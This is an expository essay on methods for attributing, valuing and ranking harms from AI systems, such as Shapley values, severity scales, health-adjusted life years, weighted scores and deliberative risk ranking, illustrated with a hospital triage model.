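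Giving every harm a single cause forces the shares to sum to 100%. The Global Burden of Disease study does this when it estimates how much health people lose to each disease worldwide. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* objects that this makes the causes look independent, even though removing one may not reduce the total by the amount listed beside it. The hospital would create the same illusion by filing all 4 harms under "model error".

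### Dividing the harm with Shapley values

A fairer-looking division comes from game theory. Shapley asked how members of a group should divide a payoff that they earned together. As *The Shapley value for a fair division of group discounts* explains, he let the members join one after another, noted how much each added to the group's payoff on joining, and averaged these amounts over every possible order. An analyst can do the same with causes by removing them one after another. The Shapley value of cause i is

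φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the number of harms that removing the set of causes S would prevent. The sum runs over all n! orders, and S contains whichever causes come before i in each order.

| Order of removal | Harms prevented by removing model error | Harms prevented by removing overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Model error first | 4 | 0 |
| Overreliance first | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

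Each cause receives 2 of the 4 harms, or 50%. The shares always add up to the harm that removing every cause would prevent, a property that *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* calls efficiency. *Mathematical indices for the influence of risk factors* applies the method to deaths from a disease and proves that it gives the same result as an "equal attribution index". In its example, this index splits each death equally among the risk factors that the patient had.

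Ferguson and colleagues used the same averaging, under the name "average attributable fraction", on data about ischaemic stroke from 32 countries. They randomly sampled 10,000 of the more than 3.6 million possible orders of ten risk factors. Together the ten factors accounted for 88.6% of strokes, including 23.0% attributed to high blood pressure and 19.5% to physical inactivity. The share for inactivity was only 16.5% when the calculation ignored its effects on other factors, such as blood pressure. To include those effects, the researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, and they caution that the accuracy of the results depends on the accuracy of the diagram.

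Shapley values don't measure how much harm an intervention would prevent. The model's share is 2 harms, but correcting the model would prevent 4, or none if the nurses already caught every error. For the stroke patient delayed by both a low ranking and a broken scanner, removing the first cause prevents nothing and removing the second prevents the injury, whichever order the analyst chooses, so each cause again receives 50%. A harm that needs both remedies is therefore divided in the same way as one that either remedy would prevent.

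Most real measures only reduce a cause, and the shares are no better a guide to the effects of such measures. Halving the model's errors would prevent 2 harms, and so would halving the rate at which nurses miss them. Doing both would leave 100 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 harm, so the two measures together would prevent 3 harms, not 4. If the better model led nurses to miss 60% of its errors, halving the errors would leave 3 harms and prevent only 1. Ferguson and colleagues describe both effects in medicine. An earlier change in diet prevents some of the strokes that blood-pressure treatment might have prevented, and it also changes how many people have high blood pressure.

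Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide a bill or blame among people who all contributed. To choose between remedies, however, the hospital needs to know how many harms each would prevent, given what else it is going to do. It also needs to specify each remedy. Ferguson and colleagues point out that "removing" a bad diet is vague, because people can improve their diets in many ways, with different effects on stroke. "Removing overreliance" is just as vague, because the hospital could train the nurses, hire more of them, or hide the model's ranking until they have made their own, and each would leave a different number of errors uncaught.

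## How consequences are valued

A hospital can choose between two remedies by counting the harms each would prevent, provided the harms are of the same kind. If one remedy would spare four patients a lasting injury and the other would stop staff from reading 500 patients' records without permission, the hospital also has to judge how bad a lasting injury is compared with a breach of privacy.

### Descriptions and severity labels

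A description such as "a stroke patient waited two hours longer and lost the use of an arm" does not specify how bad the consequence was. Many severity labels combine a description with a valuation, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

An early severity scale in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, has a "moderate" level that covers both non-fatal injuries and material effects on finances, property or civil liberties. The label doesn't show whether a person broke a leg or lost money. Grouping these harms also treats them as about equally bad, which is a valuation even though it is worded like a definition. The level also includes injuries that nearly happened, so a pedestrian who jumps clear of a car gets the same label as one who breaks a leg.

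The World Health Organization's classes of harm to patients (none, mild, moderate, severe and death) are more descriptive. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a study of whether language models repeat clinicians' errors, used them to rate how much harm each error could do. "Severe" covers cases such as a patient who needs a life-saving intervention and has major permanent harm, both of which a doctor can look for in the patient's file. But the order of the classes is still a valuation. "Death" includes a death that the incident brought forward, so a dying patient who loses a few days is counted as more seriously harmed than a thirty-year-old who loses the use of both legs.

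The hospital can avoid much of this confusion by recording what happened in one column and the severity label in another. A patients' group that disagrees with a label can then change it without repeating the investigation.

### Two schemes for harm from AI

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed its AI Harm Framework partly by annotating about 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) lists four elements of AI harm: an entity (a person, place or thing), harm that the entity experienced or could reasonably have experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The link is direct if the harm would not have occurred without that behaviour, even when there were other causes. By this definition, the long waits at the hospital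 were directly linked to the system's behaviour.

The framework divides harm into tangible and intangible harm. Tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or damage to property, is material, so a third party can verify it. Nobody can directly observe intangible harm, which includes unequal treatment, violations of rights, loss of privacy and loss of trust. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, an AI-controlled camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would call this a disappointment, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

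The division between tangible and intangible harms reflects how easily people can observe a harm, not how bad it is. In CSET's application of the framework to the database, scraped skin is a tangible harm, while a wrongful accusation based on someone's nationality involves an intangible one. That version also no longer distinguishes intangible harms that occurred from those that might occur, because the reports often lack the necessary detail. A count of intangible harms may therefore include some that never happened, so it is not readily comparable to a count of injuries. Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work, so their framework identifies and sorts harms without valuing them.

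Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, added a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A language model reads the reports on each incident and identifies the harms in ten categories adapted from CSET's. It then rates the severity of each harm in a separate step, without seeing the commentary in the original reports, because Mylius found that the commentary contributed to errors.

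Tangible harms are easier to quantify. MIT FutureTech, a research group, published a version of the scale with a survey of experts. In that version, level 3 means 1 to 99 casualties, a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million, or "widespread to institutionalized discrimination". The discrimination criterion leaves much more to the rater's judgment. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents may have ratings that differ from a human's by one or two points, and the differences were more frequent in the qualitative categories.

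In Mylius's ratings, a 3 for privacy is worse than a 2 for privacy, but not necessarily as bad as a 3 for physical harm. Averaging an incident's ratings across categories, or taking the highest as its overall severity, assumes that a level is equally bad in every category, which Mylius does not claim.

The scale has since grown to 13 categories, including psychological harm. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the language model now agrees with human experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, though the article reporting this is not yet published. The scale rates single incidents, so it misses harm that accumulates across many events, such as the nurses' gradual loss of skill. Its lowest level also includes incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type, so if a newspaper describes a delayed patient but doesn't mention that the patient's records leaked,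 the leak will look negligible.

MIT wrote on an earlier page of the tracker that its numerical criteria support "objective assessment". The criteria help two raters agree that a company lost $2 million, but whether that loss deserves a score of 3 is a different kind of question, which a more precise threshold doesn't settle.

### Ordinal scales

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means they show which of two harms is worse but not by how much. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, favour ordinal ratings for incident data because the available information rarely justifies assuming how far apart the levels are.

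Averaging the ratings reintroduces that assumption. Suppose the hospital records two harms in April, rated 1 and 4, and two in May, both rated 3. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so May looks worse. If the hospital had numbered its levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead, the order of the levels would be the same, but April would average 500.5 and May 100. The analyst cannot tell from an ordinal scale which numbering is right. The second may well be closer for financial losses, since the upper limit of most financial levels in the MIT FutureTech version is 100 times that of the level below.

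### Money

Money can show how much larger one loss is than another, because a loss of $2,000 is twice a loss of $1,000. Some consequences, such as a repair bill, are already measured in money. For others, the analyst has to infer a price, often from what people would pay to avoid a small risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $5 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the $5 million the value of a statistical life. It is a price for many small reductions in risk and does not measure what a particular person would accept in exchange for certain death.

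Valuing deaths by what people pay for protection assumes that they understand small probabilities and that their payments show how much they care. Payments also depend on income, so a rich district will pay more than a poor one for the same protection. An analyst who uses each district's own figure will conclude that deaths in the rich district are worse. Using one figure for everyone avoids this, but someone has to decide that equal treatment matters more here than what each group would pay.

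Other ways of setting a price also leave out some harm. If a hospital values a lost arm by lost wages, it counts only the cost of treatment for a retired patient, who has no wages to lose.

### Health-adjusted life years

Health economists often measure harm in years of life, adjusted for health. Each year has a weight between 0, for a state as bad as death, and 1, for full health. To find the weight for a year with a disability, researchers may ask people how many healthy years they consider as good as ten years with it. An answer of seven gives a weight of 0.7.

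Suppose the stroke patient who lost the use of an arm was in full health before and has 20 years to live. The loss is

20 × (1 − 0.7) = 6 health-adjusted years.

Another patient, who would have lived five more years in full health, dies while waiting in the queue. This measure counts the death as a loss of 5 years, so it ranks the arm injury as worse. The World Health Organization's classes rank the death as worse. The two methods agree on the medical facts, but those facts alone don't determine which outcome is worse.

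Adjusted life years have two common versions. Quality-adjusted life years count the health that people have or gain, while disability-adjusted life years count the health they lose, by adding the years lost to early death to the weighted years lived with a disability. Both assume that length and quality of life trade off at a constant rate, and usually that a year counts the same whoever lives it. Under these assumptions, saving the life of someone who already has a disability yields fewer adjusted years than saving the life of someone without one, which critics regard as discrimination. The method also does not count privacy violations that leave a person's health unchanged.

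### Weighted scores

A weighted score can include consequences that have no natural unit in common. The analyst scores each consequence on several attributes, usually from 0 to 1, gives each attribute a weight, and adds up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the score on attribute i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights sum to 1.

Suppose the hospital compares two risks by their consequences. Risk X is a computer failure that leaves urgent patients waiting. It scores 0.8 on physical harm and 0.2 on violated rights. Risk Y is a model that ranks patients lower because of the group they belong to, though nurses correct most of the errors. It scores 0.3 on physical harm and 0.9 on violated rights.

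| Weight on physical harm | Weight on violated rights | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The facts about the computers and the model are the same in every row, but the ranking changes when the weight on physical harm passes 7/12, or about 0.58. X is slightly worse with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and Y is clearly worse with equal weights.

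A weight means little until the analyst defines what 0 and 1 stand for on its scale. Suppose the hospital redefines the top of the physical scale as something twice as bad. The physical scores fall by half, to 0.4 for X and 0.15 for Y. If the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, X now scores 0.32 and Y 0.45, so the ranking reverses although nobody's judgement has changed. To keep the original ranking, and the judgement behind it, the hospital would have to raise the weight on physical harm to 0.75. It is therefore a mistake to ask people how important "physical harm" is in general. Decision analysts instead ask how bad a move from the bottom to the top of one scale is, compared with the same move on another.

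Adding the terms also assumes that the attributes don't affect each other's value. This assumption fails if people think an injury is worse when discrimination caused it. The sum would include the injury and the discrimination, but not how much worse they are in combination.

### Who should set the weights

Doctors know better than anyone else at the hospital what a two-hour delay does to a stroke patient, so they have the authority to score physical harm, but not to decide how much it matters compared with a violation of rights. The hospital's managers can compare the two, but the hospital bears some of the costs and may find one kind of harm cheaper to prevent. The people who could be seriously injured or lose their privacy have the strongest claim to be heard, though current patients may care little about people who will use the hospital in ten years.

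Another approach is to derive weights from moral philosophy. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) classifies more than 66 types of harm and proposes to use major ethical theories to weight features such as duration and irreversibility. This could expose harms that a hospital's managers overlook, but the theories disagree. A theory of rights, for example, will give much more weight to the secret reading of a neighbour's medical record than a theory that counts only welfare, so someone still has to choose between the theories or decide how much each counts.

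Averaging people's weights doesn't settle which risk is worse either. If half of a panel gives physical harm a weight of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and Y comes out worse, although half of the panel thinks X is much worse. The hospital would learn more from the break-even weight of 0.58 and the number of people on each side of it. It could also have the panel discuss the risks and rank each one as a whole, which avoids explicit weights.

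My preference among these groups would not matter if the hospital hid the weights. Whichever group sets them, the hospital should publish them with the scores so that a patient with other priorities can recalculate the ranking.

### Counting lost trust twice

Suppose a newspaper reports the long waits, and people in the area lose trust in the hospital. Over the next year, 20 people with chest pain stay at home, and two of them suffer lasting heart damage. The hospital's board gives each lasting injury 10 points and the loss of trust 30, for a total of 50. If the board chose 30 partly because of patients who stay away, it has counted the heart damage twice.

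The decision analyst Ralph Keeney distinguished means objectives, which people value because they lead to something else, from ends objectives, which people value for themselves. To tell them apart, an analyst keeps asking why an objective matters. For example, short waits matter because patients get treatment sooner, and early treatment matters because more patients survive in good health. Survival and health need no further reason, so they are ends. A total of the value of consequences should include only ends, because including means would count the same value twice.

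Loss of trust may be bad both in itself and because it makes people stay away. The board can separate the two parts by asking how bad the loss would be if nobody stayed away because of it. The injuries count for 20 points, so the correct total is 30 if the answer is 10 points and 20 if the answer is zero.

A consequence that matters only because it leads to harm can still be valued as a proxy for that harm. Waiting time is easier to measure than lasting injury, so a hospital may assign a value to hours of waiting and leave out the injuries they cause. It can't add the two values together, because that would count the injuries twice.

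*Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that the RAND Corporation developed for the US Department of Homeland Security. The method requires a set of attributes that is complete, concise and "unique", meaning that each attribute covers a distinct dimension of risk. Uniqueness is hard to achieve, even in the report's own list, which includes deaths and injuries but also loss of public confidence in safety and security, rated low, medium or high. An attack that kills many people will usually lower confidence as well. Both attributes belong on the list if its users treat lost confidence as a further harm, but not if they treat it as another sign of how many people died.

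Incident data raise the same difficulty. Giudici and colleagues analysed 1,498 incidents from the AI Incident Tracker, each rated for direct, indirect and inferred severity on ten types of harm, for a total of 30 ratings per incident. Adding the ratings together could count fraud after a leak twice, under both privacy and financial loss. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that even distinguishing primary impacts from secondary ones is harder than it seems.

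Giudici and colleagues keep the three kinds of severity as separate dimensions instead of adding the ratings. They use extensions of the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to calculate how concentrated the ratings are for each type of harm. Ratings were most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. High concentration doesn't necessarily mean that a harm is grave, and they conclude only that these types may deserve closer examination.

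### Harms without a common measure

Every method that produces a single number assumes that the harms share a common measure. Some philosophers deny that they do. Their best argument starts from a case in which neither of two harms seems worse, such as a permanently stiff finger and the disclosure of a patient's psychiatric record. If the two harms were exactly equal, making the finger slightly less stiff would make the injury the lesser harm. Yet many people would still say that neither is worse. The original harms are therefore not equal, and no pair of numbers can represent them, because if neither of two numbers is larger, they are equal.

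The usual reply to doubts about comparing different harms on one scale is that a hospital has one budget. If it spends $100,000 on protecting records when the same money would have prevented three injuries, it has in effect set an exchange rate between the two harms, and it would do better to set one openly. The hospital does have to decide even without a common measure, but that doesn't make the rate correct, since a person may have to choose between two things without believing that one is better. The doubts could also come from ignorance about how bad each harm is, and more careful thought might then remove them.

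An analyst can often rank two risks without settling the dispute over weights. If one risk is worse than the other on every attribute, it is worse overall whatever the weights. If each is worse on some attributes, one may still be worse overall across the whole range of acceptable weights. For example, a board that agreed only that physical harm deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.5 could rank Y as worse than X.

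### Extra weight for catastrophes

The rival triage model, whose rare fault delays 390 urgent patients at once, has the same expected loss in hours as the model with steady small delays. Many people would still consider the rare failure worse, and some of their reasons don't depend on giving catastrophes extra weight. Long waits probably do disproportionate damage, which total hours don't measure. Delaying 390 patients at once would also fill the wards and so harm other people, whose injuries should be included in the calculation.

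Those who want to give large disasters extra weight beyond these corrections can argue that nobody knows all the consequences of a disaster that has never happened. A society may lose the hospitals, officials and skills it needs to recover, and an average over many decades is little help if the first disaster permanently ends the activity. One way to add the weight is to value n deaths in a single event as nᵃ, where a > 1. If a is 1.2, 100 deaths in one event count as much as about 251 separate deaths.

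The argument against giving large disasters extra weight is that each victim loses as much in a large disaster as in a small accident. Keeney also showed that an aversion to catastrophes can conflict with fairness. Suppose one policy exposes 100 patients to an independent 1% chance of death each, while another is certain to kill one particular patient. Both have an expected loss of one death. The first policy has a 26% chance of killing two or more people, so it ranks worse under the formula for any a above 1. Following that ranking means choosing the certain death of one known person, which most people would find hard to accept.

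The stronger argument for extra weight is that it allows for unknown consequences, but readers can't tell from an exponent how large an allowance the analyst has made. Willis and colleagues describe deaths by two figures, the average per year and the greatest number in a single episode, so readers can decide for themselves whether to give the worst case extra weight.

### Whether the source of a risk matters

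Gardoni and Murphy, in *A Scale of Risk* (2014), argue that probability and consequences leave out a central moral concern. They add a third dimension, the source of a risk, meaning the agents who create or maintain it. A risk ranks higher if its consequences are larger, its probability is greater or its source is more culpable. A later presentation, also called *A Scale of Risk*, adds how long the consequences last and raises the question of whose consequences matter.

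Two faults in the triage model, equally likely to delay patients and by the same amount, illustrate the case for this view. The supplier couldn't have foreseen one of them, but knew about the other and concealed it to make a sale. Patients have an additional complaint about the concealed fault, because the supplier risked their health for profit, and a ranking that treats the two faults as equal leaves out that wrong.

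But a patient who loses an arm is no better off if the fault was innocent. Suppose the hospital can remove only one fault, and that removing the innocent one would prevent three injuries while removing the concealed one would prevent two. If the hospital ranks the faults by culpability, it removes the concealed one, and one more patient is injured. Gardoni and Murphy could answer that preventing wrongs has value as well as preventing injuries. The hospital then has to decide how many injuries preventing a wrong is worth, and it must avoid counting the concealment twice, under both "violated rights" and "source".

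Blame is also hard to put on a scale alongside probability. Placani and Broadhead argue against the idea that people deserve more blame for imposing a greater risk. The size of a risk depends on which group the analyst puts the case in. The same patient's chance of harm may be 1% among all urgent patients but 10% among stroke patients. And someone who risks another person's life because they want that person to die is no less blameworthy when the chance of death is lower. These arguments are a reason not to merge the source of a risk and its probability into one score. They don't refute Gardoni and Murphy, who keep the two separate.

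Adams (2014), a philosopher, observes that bad outcomes sometimes follow from a risk that was right to take, and that someone may owe compensation without being at fault. If the hospital had good reason to install the model, it might still owe something to the patient who lost an arm. Ranking that injury lower because nobody was at fault would be wrong if the ranking also decided whom to compensate.

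Culpability matters most when the hospital decides whom to sue or which supplier to drop. It can also matter for prevention, since a supplier that concealed one fault may be concealing others. The hospital should then raise its estimate of how likely further faults are, but leave the severity of a two-hour wait unchanged.

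## Why the choice of categories changes the ranking

Two analysts who agree on how bad every consequence is can still rank risks differently, because they can group the consequences differently. Suppose one lists two non-overlapping risks of AI systems, "misuse" with an expected loss of 20 and "discrimination" with an expected loss of 8 in the same unit. The other finds "misuse" too vague and splits it into four kinds, each with an expected loss of 5, which moves "discrimination" from second place to first.

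| Entry | Loss, first list | Rank | Loss, second list | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 20 | 1 | – | – |
| Discrimination | 8 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Fraud | – | – | 5 | 2= |
| Cyberattacks | – | – | 5 | 2= |
| Harassment | – | – | 5 | 2= |
| Disinformation | – | – | 5 | 2= |
| Total | 28 | | 28 | |

The risks themselves are unchanged, but every kind of misuse now ranks below discrimination. Splitting misuse into three equal parts would have been enough, since a third of 20 is less than 8. The second analyst may only have wanted clearer entries, but someone who wanted to downplay misuse could split it the same way.

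Splitting can also favour misuse. If a manager divides a budget equally among the entries, misuse gets half of the money under the first list and four fifths under the second. A reader can add the four kinds of misuse back together using their expected losses, but not using their ranks alone.

### What makes a good category

Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argued in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that defining those categories requires value choices that can significantly affect the ranking.

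The hospital would face such a choice with its 150 hours of long waits, 100 of which fall on the poorly represented patient group. Suppose scanner breakdowns cause another 70 hours of waiting for different patients. If the hospital sorts the 150 hours by patient group, the poorly represented group ranks first with 100 hours, scanner breakdowns second with 70 and all other patients third with 50. If it sorts them by shift, and they are spread evenly over three shifts, scanner breakdowns rank first and each shift has 50 hours. The second ranking also doesn't show that one group bears two thirds of the long waits. Whether to list that group separately depends on how much the hospital cares about equal treatment.

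The US National Research Council (2009) summarised Morgan and colleagues' criteria for categories when it advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on ranking the products the agency regulates. Categories should be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, as in the work of Kaplan and colleagues. They should be homogeneous, meaning that people can judge them all on the same attributes. They should also fit the organisation's structure, legal duties and risk-management work, and be few enough to rank. The Council considered 15 to 30 categories feasible, depending on the technique.

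The FDA's first list had 28 categories, so it met the last criterion, but it placed "patient cables and lead wires" beside categories as broad as "vaccines" and "processed food". The Council warned that such different levels of detail could obscure the value of the ranking. Cables would probably rank low even if each one were fairly dangerous, because the category contains so little.

The criteria exclude many bad lists, but they don't settle how finely to divide a risk. A list with one entry for misuse can be as exhaustive, exclusive and homogeneous as a list with four entries for different kinds of misuse. Only fit with the organisation could favour one list over the other. A company with a single team for all misuse has a reason to keep one entry, while a company with separate teams for fraud and cyberattacks has a reason to split it. The two companies' rankings will then differ even if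 they face identical risks.

### Where to start

Analysts can sort the same environmental harm by activity (power plants), by what enters the environment (sulphur oxides), by route of exposure (outdoor air) or by effect (lung disease). One person's illness may belong under all four headings. Morgan and colleagues advised most organisations to start with environmental loadings (the pollutants released) or with initiating events. This makes the first draft less likely to count a harm twice, because a scenario usually has one initiating event but may have many effects.

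They added that the resulting categories usually need changes to account for other considerations, and that a final list can borrow from several schemes. The criteria may explain why these changes are needed. If the hospital started from initiating events, it might list a mistyped blood pressure, a mistyped age, a faulty update from the supplier and dozens of others, too many to rank. It could merge the typing errors. It might also want a separate category for delays to the poorly represented group, because a manager is responsible for equal treatment. That category would be defined by who is harmed and the others by how the trouble began, so the hospital would have to check again for overlap.

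Morgan and colleagues thought it could be useful to repeat a ranking with different categories, but doubted that agencies would have the resources or patience. Convening a panel several times is expensive, but a hospital that already has a table of scenarios can regroup the rows in a few minutes and check whether the top entry stays at the top.

### Real lists of environmental risks

American environmental agencies have produced dozens of rankings with different categories. The first came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1987, when 75 scientists and managers compared 31 environmental problems. Konisky (1999), in *Comparative Risk Projects*, explains that EPA staff defined the problems by how laws were written and programmes were organised. This made it easy to compare the ranking with the agency's budget. But the list mixed pollutants with sources, such as mining waste,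 and with the people exposed, such as workers. Many later projects copied the list even though EPA's scientific advisers had objected that it had no consistent basis for comparison and did not deal with double counting.

Konisky examined 39 rankings of risks to human health and found that no two projects had used exactly the same list. Outdoor air pollution shows the effect of this:

| Project | Entries for outdoor air pollution | Result |
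|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Air pollution | 4 on a scale from 1 to 10 |
| EPA Region X | Air toxics plus small particles | High |
| | Criteria air pollutants | Medium |
| Arizona | Fine particulate matter | High |
| | Hazardous air pollutants | Medium |
| | Other air pollutants, except lead | Low |

Air quality varies from place to place, which explains some of the difference. The judges also differed, since a public committee did the ranking in Vermont and experts did it in the other two. But one project gives three answers to the question of whether outdoor air is a serious problem in Arizona.

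To compare the projects, Konisky merged related entries and compiled two lists of the ten most serious problems, using a "highest" rule for one and an "average" rule for the other. Arizona's outdoor air, which had three ratings, would be a high risk under the "highest" rule and a medium risk under the "average" rule. Several medium risks may together be worse than one high risk, but neither rule can show this because verbal ratings such as "medium" cannot be added up.

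### The deliberative method

Several of the same researchers also tried to improve how people rank the categories once they are chosen. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, criticized most earlier rankings for using materials and procedures that made it hard to compare risks on every important attribute. They also wrote that no one had tested whether the rankings were valid or whether another group would reproduce them.

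Their method separates the facts, which experts supply, from the value judgements, which belong to the participants. EPA's *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* describes the participants as "jury-like groups of laypersons". In the version that researchers later used for homeland security, a session has five stages:

1. Participants read a summary sheet on each risk. Every sheet has four pages and gives the same attributes, such as average deaths per year, in a table on the first page. The rest explains how the harm arises, who is exposed and what people already do about it.
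2. Each participant ranks the risks as wholes, using the sheets and their own judgement.
3. Each participant also ranks the attributes by importance. The organisers calculate the ranking of risks that these answers imply, much as attribute weights imply one in a weighted score, and the participant considers why the two rankings differ.
4. The group discusses the risks and produces a joint ranking.
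5. Each participant makes a final individual ranking, which may depart from the group's.

The third stage does not treat the calculated ranking as correct. Someone who says that deaths matter most but gives a high rank to a risk that kills few people may have overlooked a number on the sheet, or may have a good reason that the list of attributes leaves out. The final stage makes it harder for the group to force people to agree.

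### A school with 22 risks

To test the method, the researchers invented a middle school whose pupils faced 22 health and safety risks. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, had 218 risk managers rank such risks, alone and in groups. The rankings of whole risks were reasonably consistent with those calculated from the attributes, and participants were satisfied with the process and results. Agreement also grew during the sessions, with the average correlation between two participants' rankings rising from 0.59 to 0.86 (1 would mean identical orders, and about 0 unrelated ones).

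People and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. This can happen because a risk that is worse on nearly every attribute will rank high under most weightings of those attributes. Consistency and agreement were lower for risks that the researchers called high-variance.

The method also worked in a different culture. In *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010), five groups of Chinese participants ranked ten environmental hazards, and average agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.70.

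These results are good evidence that the sessions bring out stable judgements about a given list. They are weaker evidence that the judgements are right, because both ranking procedures use the same sheets, so an error in a sheet would affect both. The method also can't correct for how the organisers divided up the risks before the participants arrived, and the results don't show what would have happened if they had merged two of the school's risks or split one into four.

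### Natural disasters and terrorism

In autumn 2012, researchers applied the method to homeland security in three workshops in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica. The 26 participants, mostly recruited through online advertisements, each received $100 for a session of five to six hours. They compared ten hazards on 17 attributes, including deaths, economic damage, psychological harm and how well scientists understand the hazard.

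| Hazard | Type | Participants' final order | Order by expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | Natural | 1 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | Natural | 2 | 4= |
| Earthquakes | Natural | 3 | 3 |
| Tornadoes | Natural | 4 | 4= |
| Nuclear detonation | Terrorism | 5 | 2 |
| Explosive bombings | Terrorism | 6 | 7 |
| Toxic chemical accident | Accident | 7 | 8 |
| Oil spill | Accident | 8 | 9 |
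| Anthrax attack | Terrorism | 9 | 6 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Terrorism | 10 | 10 |

Agreement rose in all three groups, though in one it rose only from 0.44 to 0.54, which could be chance. In a statistical analysis, participants' final rankings depended on both the group's ranking and their own first ranking, so they had not simply copied the group. Participants gave an average of 4.5 out of 6 when asked whether the Department of Homeland Security should use such rankings in its decisions. They were 26 volunteers, so their views cannot represent the country's.

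Participants disagreed most about terrorist nuclear detonation. One group ranked it first, another third and another sixth. The disagreement was mainly about how likely it was, and its summary sheet also had the widest range of estimates.

The researchers concluded that the participants were more concerned about natural disasters than about terrorism. That conclusion depends partly on the categories, because nobody ranked "terrorism" as one entry. A merged entry would have at least as many expected deaths as nuclear detonation alone, so it would rank first or second by that measure, above earthquakes and hurricanes. If the natural hazards were merged too, they would rank above terrorism, because each of the four terrorist hazards can be paired with a different natural one that has more expected deaths: nuclear detonation with influenza, anthrax with earthquakes, bombings with hurricanes and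 cyberattacks with tornadoes. The broad comparison therefore holds for these ten hazards, but whether hurricanes rank above terrorism depends on how terrorism is categorized.

The Department has also had to decide which of its cross-border threats, from drug smuggling to invasive species, stand out from the rest. A ranking alone does not show this, because the first and second risks may be almost equal or very far apart. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the Department reached a consensus.

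### Using the method for machine-learning systems

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of AI risks made with the deliberative method, but its treatment of values would be easy to apply to them. Patients, nurses and managers could rank the hospital's risks the same way participants ranked the school's, and the difference between their holistic and calculated rankings would be just as informative.

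The summary sheets would be harder to produce. EPA's *2000 Progress Report* (2000) describes early work on sheets for an invented county in the American Midwest as very labour-intensive. The homeland-security team reviewed more than 400 technical reports and publications for ten hazards, and some of its estimates still ranged over several orders of magnitude. The hospital has no such literature on its triage model. Like the homeland-security team, it could give low, best and high estimates, and use words where it has no numbers. But if the range is as wide as it was for nuclear terrorism, the participants may end up arguing about a likelihood that none of them can settle.

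Each sheet must also state whether its estimates include the effect of existing safeguards. Konisky distinguishes residual risk, which remains under present controls, from inherent risk, which would exist without them. With the nurses' corrections, the model's ranking errors add 195 hours a year to patients' waits. Without the corrections, 300 patients would each wait two extra hours, or 600 hours in all. A different risk that adds 400 hours would therefore rank above the model's errors if the sheet used residual risk, and below them if it used inherent risk.

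Links between entries are a more serious obstacle, because each sheet describes only one risk. The sheets on "model error" and "overreliance by nurses" would each correctly report four harmed patients, and participants would rank both entries high without knowing that these were the same four people. Longer discussion would not help unless someone pointed this out. The organisers could name on each sheet the other entries that share its harms, but for the AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains they would have to check 276 pairs. For a single system such as the triage model, writing each sheet about a separate scenario would be simpler.

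Category names may also influence participants, since "discrimination" and "misuse" provoke strong feelings before anyone reads the figures. The EPA-funded investigators planned an experiment in which some people would see only tables of numbers labelled "Risk A", "Risk B" and so on. The hospital could try the same with its own sheets and compare the results.

The hospital should also publish more than the final ranking. The investigators wanted decision makers to receive a "thick description" that shows where participants agreed and disagreed and which risks are likely to cause problems. The hospital's description should include the table of scenarios behind the sheets. A patients' group that objects to the categories could then regroup the rows and produce its own ranking. Morgan and colleagues hoped that groups outside the agencies would produce independent rankings of this kind.

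## What a likelihood and severity matrix can and cannot rank

A deliberative ranking takes a panel, a set of summary sheets and most of a day. Many organisations use a quicker method called a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one axis and severity along the other. An assessor picks a level on each axis and reads a rating, such as "low" or "high", from the cell where the two meet.

### Building and reading a matrix

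The designer first divides each axis into bands. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* advises that each axis should span every outcome considered possible, typically with three to eight bands. The designer can define the bands with words, such as "remote", or with numbers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), which covers general-purpose AI, gives an example with five levels on each axis. Likelihood 1 is a chance below 1%, and likelihood 5 is a chance above 90%. Severity 1 is a mild inconvenience, and severity 5 is a death or more than $10 million of damage.

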